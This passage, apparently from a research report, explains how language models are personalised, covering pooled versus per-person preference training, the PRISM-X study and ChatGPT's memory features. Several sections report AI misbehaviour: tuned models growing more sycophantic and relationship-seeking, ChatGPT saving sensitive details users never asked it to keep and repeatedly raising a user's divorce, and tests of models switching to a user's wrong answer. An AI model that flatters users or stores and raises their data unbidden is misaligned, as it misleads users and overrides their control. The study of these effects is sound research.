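So far nothing has gone wrong. A gap of 0.04 is almost a tie, and the public is almost evenly split.

The problem arises when the company trains the policy on these scores. In idealised RLHF, this training multiplies the odds of A by e^(Δ/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the odds before training are 1. With β at 0.1, training raises them to e^0.4, or about 1.5, so the model gives answer A 60% of the time. With β at 0.01, training raises them to e^4, or about 55, so the model gives answer A 98% of the time.

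| Training | How often people who prefer A get A | How often people who prefer B get B | Average over everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled, β = 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 50.2% |
| Pooled, β = 0.01 | 98% | 2% | 51% |
| A separate answer for each group | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the weaker penalty, people who prefer B almost never get it, though they are nearly half the public. The average still rises by one percentage point, so a company that looked only at the average would see a small improvement. If the company set β at 1, the model would give A 51% of the time, in proportion to the public's preferences, but Barreto and colleagues point out that this leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

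Real training stops short of this ideal solution, and a reward model may well be wrong by more than 0.04, so with a split this close the model could end up favouring either answer. A model given the user's identity can satisfy everyone only if each person firmly prefers one answer. If every person instead picks A 51% of the time and B otherwise, knowing who is asking doesn't help, and no model can do better than 51%.

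Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that pooling optimises for an "average user" who may not exist. In the example above, the model ends up serving the majority, but it does serve an average user when a compromise answer is available. Suppose 40% of people want a long answer, 40% want a short one and 20% want a medium one, and those who want long or short answers prefer medium to the opposite extreme. The medium answer then beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. If the starting model gives all three equally often, training with β at 0.1 makes it give the medium answer about 97% of the time, even though only 20% of people like that answer best.

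### The people and the four models

The experiment builds on PRISM, a dataset from 2023. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave, talked to 21 language models and rated the answers, about 46 per person on average. In September 2025, 530 of them returned. They came from 52 countries, but 42% were from the UK or the US and nearly two thirds described themselves as white.

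| Model | How the researchers made it |
| --- | --- |
| Generic | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, as Meta released it |
| Pooled | The same model, trained further on all the PRISM ratings together |
| Per-person | The same model, trained on the same ratings with a record of who gave each one |
| Prompted | Llama without further training, with a description of the user in its system prompt |

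The prompted model had four variants, which combined two descriptions of the user with two sizes of Llama, and each participant used one variant. The shorter description gave basic facts, such as age, gender and job. The fuller one added the user's own statement from 2023 and a summary of their tastes that GPT-4o had written from their conversations and ratings. Half of the participants got the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the rest got the one with 8 billion.

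Each participant went through four rounds. In one round they could talk about anything, and in the others they talked about their values, a controversial subject or their emotional wellbeing. In every round they wrote an opening message, saw four answers side by side under neutral labels such as "Model A", and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

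### Ten soft tokens for each user

To train the pooled model, Kirk and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that works on pairs of answers and needs no separate reward model. For each pair, training reduces the following loss:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)) ] )

The person preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂. The model in training gives an answer the probability π, the starting model gives it π₀, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z). The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. DPO has the same ideal solution as training with a pooled reward model, so the same arithmetic applies. The researchers set β at 0.5, a mild setting. In theory, if the starting model gave both answers equal probability, a 60–40 split in people's preferences would become a split of about 69–31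 in the trained model's answers, and the minority would still get its preferred answer almost a third of the time.

P-DPO, the per-person version of the method, adds ten soft tokens to the start of each user's conversations. A language model converts each ordinary token into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft token is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any word, and training adjusts those numbers to lower the loss.

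Forty-six ratings would be very little data for learning ten such lists from scratch. The method therefore learns ten shared sets of soft tokens, V₁ to V₁₀, and blends them differently for each person:

user's soft tokens = c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + … + c₁₀V₁₀

Only the ten coefficients c₁ to c₁₀ belong to the individual. The shared sets and the model's adjusted weights serve everyone. Training also adds up two losses for each rating:

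total loss = α × loss with the user's own soft tokens + (1 − α) × loss with a generic set

With α at 0.5, both count equally. The generic set captures what users have in common, and the model falls back on it for people it has no ratings from.

### Small gains from tailoring

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with generic (out of 100) | Weekly price compared with generic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
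| Per-person | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

If participants had chosen at random, each model would have received 25% of first choices. Further training on PRISM ratings clearly helped, but fitting the model to each person added much less. The per-person model beat the pooled one by 1.46 points out of 100. Its lead in first choices narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. When participants ranked the models after talking to them, they had an estimated 51% chance of putting the per-person model above the pooled one.

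Even the 1.46-point gap depends on how the analysis handles technical failures. About 7% of conversations contained an error message instead of an answer, and the pooled model had more of these errors than the others. The researchers adjusted for the errors statistically. When they instead dropped every round with an error, the gap fell to about 0.7 points, and when they dropped every participant who had seen one, it fell to 0.4. The lead in first choices hardly changed.

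Participants also picked the opening answer that felt most personalised to them. The pooled model had no information about the individual, yet it did about as well on this question as the per-person model. The prompted model, which had a description of the user, came last. In 79% of rounds people picked the same answer for both questions, so they may often have judged an answer personalised mainly because they thought it was good.

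Kirk and colleagues suggest that most people share many preferences, so training on a varied group benefits nearly all of them. They also note that a pooled model can tell different needs apart from the question. If people who ask about a break-up mostly like warmth and people who ask about tax mostly like brevity, the model can learn both habits without knowing who is asking. The set-up also used ten coefficients per person and an instruction to keep answers to about 50 words, which may have left little room for individual differences to show.

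A small average gain can also hide large gains for a few people. A gain of 1.46 points could mean that everyone rated the per-person model slightly higher, or that one person in ten rated it about 15 points higher and the rest rated both models the same.

### Length and flattery

Both tuned models wrote longer answers, and people tended to choose longer answers. The first replies averaged 355 characters from the tuned models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick a reply by 1.57. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, so from length alone one would expect its odds, relative to the generic model, to be:

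1.57^(−0.44) ≈ 0.82

The measured figure was 0.80. Length could therefore account for nearly all of the prompted model's poor showing in first choices.

Reply length also accounts for much of the tuned models' success. Before adjustment for length, the odds of a first choice relative to the generic model were 1.46 for the per-person model and 1.31 for the pooled one. After adjustment, they were 1.14 and 1.02. Kirk and colleagues take the per-person model's remaining advantage as a sign that it had learned something about individuals besides a taste for long answers. The evidence for this is thin, because the confidence interval around 1.14 begins at 1.00, and in the final rankings both tuned models had the same adjusted odds of coming first, 1.19. But the adjustment may remove too much, since a reply is sometimes longer because it contains something the person wanted.

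Participants gave the prompted variants an average rating of 52 when the prompt included only demographic facts and 59 when it included the fuller profile, which is about what the generic model got. Their first choices did not show this difference. Prompting did not work better with the larger Llama either, as people chose its first replies less often than the smaller one's. But the leading chatbots run on far more capable models, which may make better use of information about a user, so this result is weak evidence about commercial memory features.

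The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for several traits on scales from 1 to 10. Tuned models scored higher on specificity, sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which means behaving like a friend rather than a tool. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even when length was equal. Multiplying the change in a trait by its link with ratings gives a rough idea of how much each contributed:

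| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products add up to about 6 points. The tuned models were rated about 7 points higher on average than the two untuned ones, so these four traits could explain most of the difference. These are correlations, and people may also talk longer to a model they already like. Still, nearly a third of the 6 points comes from sycophancy and relationship-seeking. The per-person model scored highest of the four models on both, so some of its small lead over the pooled model may come from flattery rather than a better fit.

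Users gave all these ratings within minutes of the conversation, and nobody had to live with the results of the advice or pay the price they named. Users' immediate reactions had also favoured the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In the PRISM-X conversations, sycophancy tended to grow on both sides, with a more sycophantic message from either the tuned model or the user followed by a more sycophantic reply. The effects were small over a few turns, and the experiment did not follow anyone for weeks.

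### The same preferences two years later

At the end of the session, Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave. After about 22 months, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, even though their experience of AI had changed. The share who used a language model daily rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%.

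People could agree with their earlier text and still want to change it. When the researchers invited them to edit it, 47% did. Some only fixed the spelling, while others softened or removed a rule. The researchers then sorted the wishes in the old and new texts into twenty groups. Only requests for guidance suited to the participant personally became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

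These figures are encouraging for a company that wants to keep a profile of each user, because a general description of someone's taste seems to remain useful for at least two years. The old ratings were still useful too, since models trained on them beat the generic model in 2025. But nobody compared them with fresh ratings, so it is unclear how much better newer ones would have worked.

The 92% figure is much weaker evidence about stale norms. Most of the statements were broad wishes for things like honesty, politeness and lack of bias. A person who asked for respectful language in 2023 can still endorse that wish in 2025 but have changed their mind about which words are respectful. Professional standards can also change while users' wishes stay the same. If the recommended dose of a medicine changes, a parent still wants accurate medical advice, but a model that gives the old dose is now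 wrong.

The method probably raised the figure too, because it is easier for people to agree with their own words than to criticise them. The 35% of PRISM participants who returned may also differ from those who did not.

People were more particular about how a company should learn their preferences. Participants rated six methods from 0 to 100 for usefulness, comfort and control. The two active methods, in which users write instructions or rate answers, averaged 74. The four passive methods, in which the system draws on information without asking users for a judgement, averaged 53. Full chat history scored about 64, because people found it fairly useful but felt it gave them less control. Psychological traits scored about 50, and facial expressions or eye movements about 36.

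Per-person tuning learns from ratings, so it is among the methods people accept most readily. But participants judged these methods from short descriptions, just after spending an hour rating answers for a study. Someone who has rated 46 answers in an ordinary app might feel differently on learning that the company had turned those ratings into a permanent profile.

### The case for personal training and its price

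Gârbacea argues that companies should stop pooling preferences altogether. With pooled preferences, someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Gârbacea would let models adapt to each user within shared safety limits, and expects this to help people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off.

The PRISM-X results weaken the practical side of this argument, at least for short conversations, because pooled training on a varied group left the average participant only slightly worse off. They do not weaken the moral side, because if pooled training fails mainly a small number of people, an average over 530 participants is a poor way to find them.

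Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, looked directly for users whose preferences differ from the majority's. They compared eight methods of training reward models to predict which answer each user would choose, using three sets of preferences. In one set, eight existing reward models stood in for users, and one of these agreed with the majority in only 33% of comparisons. A single pooled reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate reward model for each user captured them. A method that mixes individual and shared learning, closely related to the one in PRISM-X, succeeded only partly. Because the mixed method had the best average accuracy on all three sets, a company that went by the average would choose it, even though it predicts this user's choices less accurately than a separate model does.

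The study also found a drawback, which Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and trained it further on one user's preferences. On two of the three sets, it became much better at predicting the user's preferences but up to 20% worse on standard tests of safety and reasoning. The extra training rewarded only agreement with that user's taste, so the model lost some of what it had learned before. Personalization can therefore leave users worse off, because a user who gets a better tone may also get worse judgement about facts or danger.

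Both datasets with a large tax were synthetic. The third contained choices by five real people between summaries of Reddit posts. These people mostly agreed, and personalisation brought little gain or loss. The tax was also measured in reward models, and an assistant trained with them would not necessarily lose as much. In PRISM-X, the tuned models refused requests about as often as the others, which is mildly reassuring, but the participants judged conversations and did not check the models' arithmetic.

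The reliance on simulated users is a wider problem in this research. Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from a written profile. The simulated users put the four models in the right order overall but did badly at predicting individual preferences. They named the real person's favourite in 32% of rounds when they held their own conversations and in 40% when they read the person's conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings matched their own rankings 69% of the time. The simulated users also strongly favoured whichever model came first in their context, and they never raised events after GPT-4o's training cutoff. A personalisation method that does well with such users may therefore have learned little about any real person.

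### Small personal parts beside a frozen model

A full copy of the model for every user would be far too expensive, and further training risks the tax. Several research groups therefore leave the main model's weights unchanged and train a small addition for each person.

Barreto and colleagues apply this idea to the reward model. They use ratings from many people, labelled with anonymous IDs, to learn a set of shared features of answers, and then describe each person by how much they value each feature:

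score for a user = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

Suppose the two features are brevity and warmth, with invented scores. Answer A scores 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and answer B scores 0.3 and 0.9. For a user who weights brevity at w₁ = 2 and warmth at w₂ = 1, A totals 1.8 and B totals 1.5. For a user with those weights swapped, A totals 1.2 and B totals 2.1. The features stay fixed when a new user arrives, so the system has to learn only that user's few weights, which it can do from a handful of choices.

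Their mathematical analysis also shows that a fixed budget for ratings is best spent asking as many people as possible for one rating each. With a fixed group of raters, some error about the wider public remains however many ratings each person gives, but it shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows. The analysis also shows that personalisation isn't worth it when people agree with one another, because a reward model that ignores their identity then needs less data to reach the same accuracy. This fits the small gains on the Reddit summaries.

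Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personal Memory*, store more about each person by compressing their past conversations into about 65,000 numbers. A shared network combines these numbers with each question the user asks and produces soft tokens for the frozen model to read. Unlike the ten soft tokens in PRISM-X, these change with every question. At two bytes each, the numbers take up about 130 kilobytes per user, or some 156 terabytes for 1.2 billion people, which a large company could easily afford.

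The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions about 20 users with long histories. The model answered 48% correctly using the method, compared with 53% when it read the whole history and 44.5% when it looked up relevant passages. The method did well on questions about why someone's preferences had changed (81%) and poorly on recall of plain facts (36%, against 53% with look-up). On a second test, with questions about long conversations between two people, it scored only 33%, compared with 51% for look-up and 71% for the full text. Compressed memory of this kind seems better suited to storing a person's tastes than specific facts, such as the name of their doctor. The model's general abilities barely suffered. Its score on school mathematics fell from 92.3% to 90.8%, and its score on a test of general knowledge rose slightly.

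Soft tokens require access to the inside of the model, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, avoid this with FABLE, a small program that sits outside an AI agent and gives it instructions. For each request, FABLE decides whether the agent should consult its memory, whether it should search or ask the user for more information, and how it should answer. Afterwards it receives a single score for the whole interaction. It models that score as:

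expected score = default score + the user's personal departure − cost of the action

FABLE learns only the middle term. It breaks each action into components, so if a user dislikes a needless question in one task, the agent becomes less likely to ask one in another. When FABLE is still uncertain about the user, it sometimes tries an alternative, but it first rules out anything the user's permissions or mandatory confirmations forbid. This is one way to personalise within the kind of fixed limits Gârbacea proposes.

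In tests on four kinds of task, FABLE matched the desired length of answers better than the agent alone and earned higher personal scores. The researchers could not show that it completed more tasks. The preferences were synthetic, so the gains have not yet been confirmed with real users.

All these methods assume that what a system learns from some users helps it adapt to others, and that assumption can fail. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, tried to learn one general instruction that would tell a frozen model how to turn any person's history into a useful profile. They began with a handwritten instruction and had a language model repeatedly improve it on one group of users. They then tested the result on 200 new users in each of two tasks: predicting how a user would categorise an item and predicting how they would rate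 a product.

The improved instruction did no better than the handwritten one, or than an instruction developed with deliberately mismatched data, in which each user's profile came from somebody else's history. The score that guided the improvement had hardly changed when the researchers mixed up the histories, so it could reward only clearer wording, which the first version already had, and not a better fit to the person. On the rating task, showing the model some of the user's relevant past ratings worked significantly better than any written profile.

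This failure concerns one model and one way of learning, so it does not rule out methods that train numerical parameters instead of rewriting text. Dong and colleagues found that a small trained network could adapt to new users from 30 to 300 choices almost as well as separate reward models trained on far more data, though those users were synthetic. Das and colleagues tested their shared network on the same 20 users whose histories they had trained it on, so their results do not show whether it would work for new users.

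Mismatched histories would also make a good control for PRISM-X. Besides being fitted to the user, its per-person model had additional soft tokens and a different training loss from the pooled model. A fifth model could have used someone else's ten coefficients for each participant. If people had rated it as highly as the model fitted to them, the 1.46 points would not have come from their individual preferences.

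## Custom instructions and memory in ChatGPT, and trials of their effects

ChatGPT adapts to individual users mainly by adding text about them to its context, the method that did worst in PRISM-X with less capable models. A user's correction can take effect in their next conversation, but the stored text can also go out of date or appear where the user doesn't want it.

### How a preference reaches the model

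Suppose a user doesn't want lentils in their recipes. The preference gets from the user to the model in six steps:

1. The user expresses it. They can write it in their custom instructions, tell ChatGPT to remember it, or just mention it while asking for something else.
2. The model, or a program that runs in the background, turns what the user said into a note. Custom instructions skip this step, because the user has already written the note.
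3. OpenAI stores the note as ordinary text with the user's account.
4. When the user asks something new, the app selects which stored text to include.
5. The app places that text in the context along with the user's message.
6. The model writes its answer from the whole context. Its weights determine how much the note affects the answer.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory was simple. The model had a tool called "bio", and any text it sent to this tool appeared in later conversations under the heading "model set context". In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, Willison quotes the part of the system prompt that explained this to the model.

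Outsiders know less about the fourth step. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to add a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation, whatever its subject. It bases this on system prompts that users have extracted from the apps. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, instead says that ChatGPT looks for relevant information when this is likely to improve a response. Both descriptions could be accurate if the app always includes a short summary and searches older chats only when needed.

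Custom instructions are the older feature, and users know exactly what they contain. A memory is the system's version of what the user said, and it may generalise too far. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) gives an example in which a reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils. ChatGPT has since remembered that the reporter doesn't care for lentils, although someone cooking for a guest who hates them could have made the same request.

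### From saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI has changed the memory feature several times, and each version relies less on the user to say what is worth keeping.

| Date | Change | First users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Test of saved memories, which the user requests or the model picks up | A small share of free and Plus users |
| September 2024 | Wider release, with a notice whenever memory changes | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
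| April 2025 | ChatGPT also draws on all past chats | Plus and Pro subscribers |
| May 2026 | "Memory sources" show some of the information behind a personalised answer | All consumer plans, on the web |
| June 2026 | A background process keeps rewriting a summary of the user | Plus and Pro subscribers in the US |

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a kindergarten teacher who has 25 pupils and prefers 50-minute lessons. Once ChatGPT has saved these details, the teacher can ask for a lesson plan without repeating them. But the model saved memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip.

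The upgrade of 10 April 2025 removed the need for a cue. OpenAI introduced a process it calls dreaming, which compiles information from a user's past chats in the background. Willison (2025) thought this made a huge difference, because ChatGPT could now behave as if it recalled earlier conversations. In June 2025, free users got a lighter version that drew only on recent chats.

It also became harder to tell where a personal detail in an answer had come from. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default model and, to address this problem, a feature called memory sources. Under a personalised answer, users can see some of the saved memories or past chats that ChatGPT used, and correct or delete them. The feature is more useful with the new model, which also draws more on uploaded files and, if connected, Gmail. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor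 behind an answer, since ChatGPT may search many chats and show only a few of the most relevant.

The June 2026 version deals with memories that go stale. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who once told ChatGPT that they were in Singapore and needed dinner. Long after the trip, the user asks for take-out that is still open. ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends McDonald's. The older system kept such a note unchanged until someone edited it. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, OpenAI conceded that saved memories "often became stale and relied on users to manually manage updates", and that they could contradict one another.

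In the new version, the background process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Rewriting summaries for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI could offer the system to free users only after reducing the computing power needed to serve them by about 80%.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives scores from OpenAI's own tests of the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's memory. Recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. Accuracy on questions where the passage of time matters rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, so the 2026 version still got about a quarter of those questions wrong.

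Some of these failures may be hard to remove. The system can use the date to work out that a trip planned for July has ended by August, but it cannot learn that a vegetarian has started eating fish unless the user mentions it or leaves a hint. Hints can also mislead, since a user who asks for a salmon recipe might be cooking for someone else.

### The em dash

The model may fail to follow a preference even when the preference is current and the app includes it in the context. For years, users complained that ChatGPT ignored formatting requests, especially requests to stop using em dashes, which many readers had come to see as a mark of AI-written text. On 14 November 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would now obey if users put the request in their custom instructions, and called this a "small-but-happy win". OpenAI confirmed the change in its own post, as Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a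 New Level of Intelligence* recounts.

Custom instructions were already part of the context, so the problem was probably in how the model responded to them. Punctuation habits are hard to suppress because a single answer has so many places where they can appear. As an invented example, if an answer has 30 places where an em dash would fit, and the instruction lowers the chance of one to 2% at each place independently, almost half the answers will still contain at least one. The user would reasonably conclude that ChatGPT had ignored the instruction.

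The em dash fix arrived with a new model, GPT-5.1, according to Telecomlive's *ChatGPT fixes one of its biggest problems*. This suggests that OpenAI trained the model to follow such custom instructions more strictly, though Altman's post didn't explain the method. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* adds that asking in a conversation still might not work. The fix didn't change the default, so people who disliked the dashes but had never opened the settings continued to get them.

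ChatGPT still doesn't always follow users' preferences. In OpenAI's tests of memory, it followed them 55.3% of the time in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026.

### A divorce in unrelated conversations

Users may not want ChatGPT to bring up what it remembers about them, even when the memory is accurate. A software engineer in Utah told The Wall Street Journal that he had mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning summer travel. For weeks and months afterwards, ChatGPT brought up his marriage in unrelated conversations. He told it that he didn't want its opinion on the divorce at every opportunity, but it "wouldn't let go of it". Harrison Dupré retells the story in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, along with a milder one about a British immigrant to the US who kept getting recommendations for British-style pubs from ChatGPT.

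The engineer really was getting divorced, so updating the memory would not have solved his problem. The system needed to leave the divorce out when it was irrelevant, as it was to most of his questions. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems for excessive personalisation, found two causes that would fit this case. The systems tended to retrieve loosely related memories when they should have retrieved none, and the models then gave those memories too much weight relative to the question.

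Chat history may worsen ChatGPT's fixation on a subject, such as a user's divorce. Each time ChatGPT raises the divorce and the user objects, the memory system has another conversation mentioning it that it can draw on later. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the system ranks old chats.

Users now have better options than complaining to the chatbot, as the engineer did. The memory summary has an option called "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the information. To delete it, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from, and remove any files or connected apps that contain the same information. Deleting only the chat may leave the saved memory in place.

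Memory can also affect answers in ways that are harder to see than in the engineer's case. Josh Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives an example in the center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026). A user mentions being stressed about money and, weeks later, asks for career advice. The chatbot recommends better-paid jobs over ones that might suit the user more, and the user has no way of knowing why. Memory sources could reveal the connection, but only if ChatGPT lists the old conversation there.

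Harrison Dupré also reports that some people who had delusional episodes during heavy ChatGPT use, and some of their relatives, believe the April 2025 memory upgrade contributed. Several lawsuits against OpenAI mention the upgrade too. The timing alone can't establish that the upgrade contributed, because OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o two weeks later, and anyone whose condition worsened that spring had probably used both.

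### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ordinary users' memories contain, which the stories about divorce and pubs don't show. It covered the saved memories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, most in Europe or the US, who had requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it to the researchers. The bio tool leaves a confirmation in the conversation record whenever it changes a memory. The researchers searched for these confirmations and traced each one to the message that had triggered it.

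They found 2,050 entries, which belonged to 65 of the 80 people. In conversations with at least one entry, about one message in eleven triggered an update. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the other 96% without one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same split in 7,051 memory updates, of which users explicitly requested 4.64%.

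The first study may have missed some requests, because the paper lists only English search terms and 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Even if the true number of requests were three times as high, ChatGPT would still have initiated 88% of the entries.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* presents these figures as a direct challenge to OpenAI's statement that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Dash and colleagues give a fairer reading of the rules. They point out that OpenAI's documentation also says ChatGPT may save useful details without a request, so automatic saving is consistent with its policy. But users who see only the statement about control probably won't expect this, and people in PRISM-X were much less comfortable with passive ways of learning their preferences than with active ones.

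The conflict with OpenAI's policy is clearer for sensitive information. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save details such as a user's health unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the memory entries, and it labelled 7% of them as containing the kinds of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Health was the most common kind, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. The labels are approximate, since they matched the researchers' own on 74% of the entries checked by hand.

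GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, mostly about what people wanted. One entry recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. Such a note could help ChatGPT give considerate advice, but could also make a passing worry look like a permanent trait.

The paper's abstract describes 84% of memories as "directly grounded in user context", but the method section defines the figure as the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's messages and earlier memories. The figure falls to 63% when the comparison covers only the user's messages in the same conversation. This overlap does not show that a memory is accurate, because a memory can reuse a person's words and get their meaning wrong.

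A second test is closer to a check of accuracy. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from what the user had written:

| Judgement | Share of entries |
| --- | --- |
| The user said it, or the entry paraphrases or summarises what they said | 77% |
| It follows logically | 14% |
| Weak support | 5% |
| No support, or a contradiction | 4% |

Some entries in the last two groups may be correct, because ChatGPT had read a file that GPT-4o did not see. In others, ChatGPT over-interpreted what the user said. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Another asked it to give somebody, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation, and ChatGPT saved the new job, creative director of a sustainable fashion brand.

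### Google DeepMind's five-day trial

In September 2026 Google DeepMind published a randomised trial of whether such memories change how people feel about a chatbot or what they do with its advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries, forgiving someone and preparing for a difficult conversation. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 992 finished the trial and passed at least one attention check.

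The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups:

- In the control group, the chatbot knew nothing about the user and kept nothing from one day to the next.
- In the memory group, it received a summary of the user's earlier sessions, which the researchers updated after each day.
- In the survey group, it received a profile from the first day on. A language model had written the profile from a long questionnaire about the user's personality, values, work and life events.

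Everyone completed the questionnaire, so the groups differed only in what the chatbot received. The researchers registered their main outcomes and planned analysis before the trial. They corrected the results on these outcomes for the number of tests, but treated all other comparisons as exploratory and did not correct them.

The table gives each difference from the control group as d, which is the difference divided by the variation in answers that the statistical model doesn't explain. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

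| Outcome | Memory | Survey | Type of analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling that the chatbot personalised its answers | +0.67* | +0.79* | Check that the treatment worked |
| Closeness to the chatbot, first session | −0.07 | +0.15 | Preregistered |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.05 | +0.07 | Preregistered |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 | Preregistered |
| Regret about sharing information | +0.08 | +0.13 | Preregistered |
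| Stated uptake of advice, first session | −0.35* | −0.41* | Exploratory |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.23* | −0.16* | Exploratory |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.17* | +0.10 | Exploratory |

Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness grew daily at about the same rate in all three groups. Over the five sessions, it averaged 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. Based on the standard errors, the true gap between memory and control is probably between −0.23 and +0.28 points, so a large effect over five days is unlikely but a small one is possible.

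To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked participants for unusual uses of a household object and had the AI offer suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Those with a personalised chatbot accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the control group. The memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions, but accepting a plausible suggestion is not in itself a mistake.

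That last result, the difference in accepted suggestions (p = 0.027), could easily be chance. The paper contains roughly thirty exploratory comparisons, enough to expect one or two to look significant even if personalisation had no effect.

After the first session, the memory and survey groups both said they were less likely to take the chatbot's advice than the control group did. This result is harder to dismiss as chance, with p-values of 0.003 for the memory group and below 0.001 for the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice from a machine that seems to know them before they have got used to it.

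This explanation cannot account for the memory group, because there was nothing to remember on the first day. But the memory and survey groups both had a system prompt full of instructions on how to personalise, including that very few of the model's responses should be generic. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this difference from the control prompt may explain the result. The personalised prompts printed in the paper also tell the model to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophising, while the control prompt does not.

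A fourth group, given the same instructions but no personal information on any day, would have separated the two causes. Without it, the comparison measures the combined effect of a personalisation prompt and personal information, including on the later days. Stated uptake rose in every group, and the survey group made up roughly half of its initial gap by the fifth session, but the memory group showed no clear sign of catching up.

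In one preregistered result, the survey group was more comfortable than the control group with asking human experts for advice at the end of the week (d = 0.29). Comfort with asking other people fell in the control and memory groups. Akbulut and colleagues think that a chatbot with a questionnaire profile may seem more machine-like, and so less of a substitute for a person. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the fall might have come from spending a week thinking about their relationships.

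The memory group may also have revealed more about themselves. The number of personal details in their transcripts rose faster from day to day than in the control group's, although the two groups described their conversations as equally intimate. This result was also exploratory, and the difference in the overall averages was not quite statistically significant.

### Memory and agreement with the user

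The trial did not measure whether personalised chatbots agreed with people too readily. Other researchers have tested this directly. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, took 598 questions with known answers from tests of science, medicine and moral judgement. For each one, they proceeded as follows:

1. A language model invented a plausible misconception that would lead a user to a particular wrong answer.
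2. Two language models acted out a conversation in which a user with this misconception talked to an assistant.
3. A commercial memory system read the conversation and extracted notes from it.
4. The model under test received the notes and answered the original question.

The researchers then calculated:

sycophancy rate = questions where the model switched to the user's wrong answer / questions it answered correctly without any context

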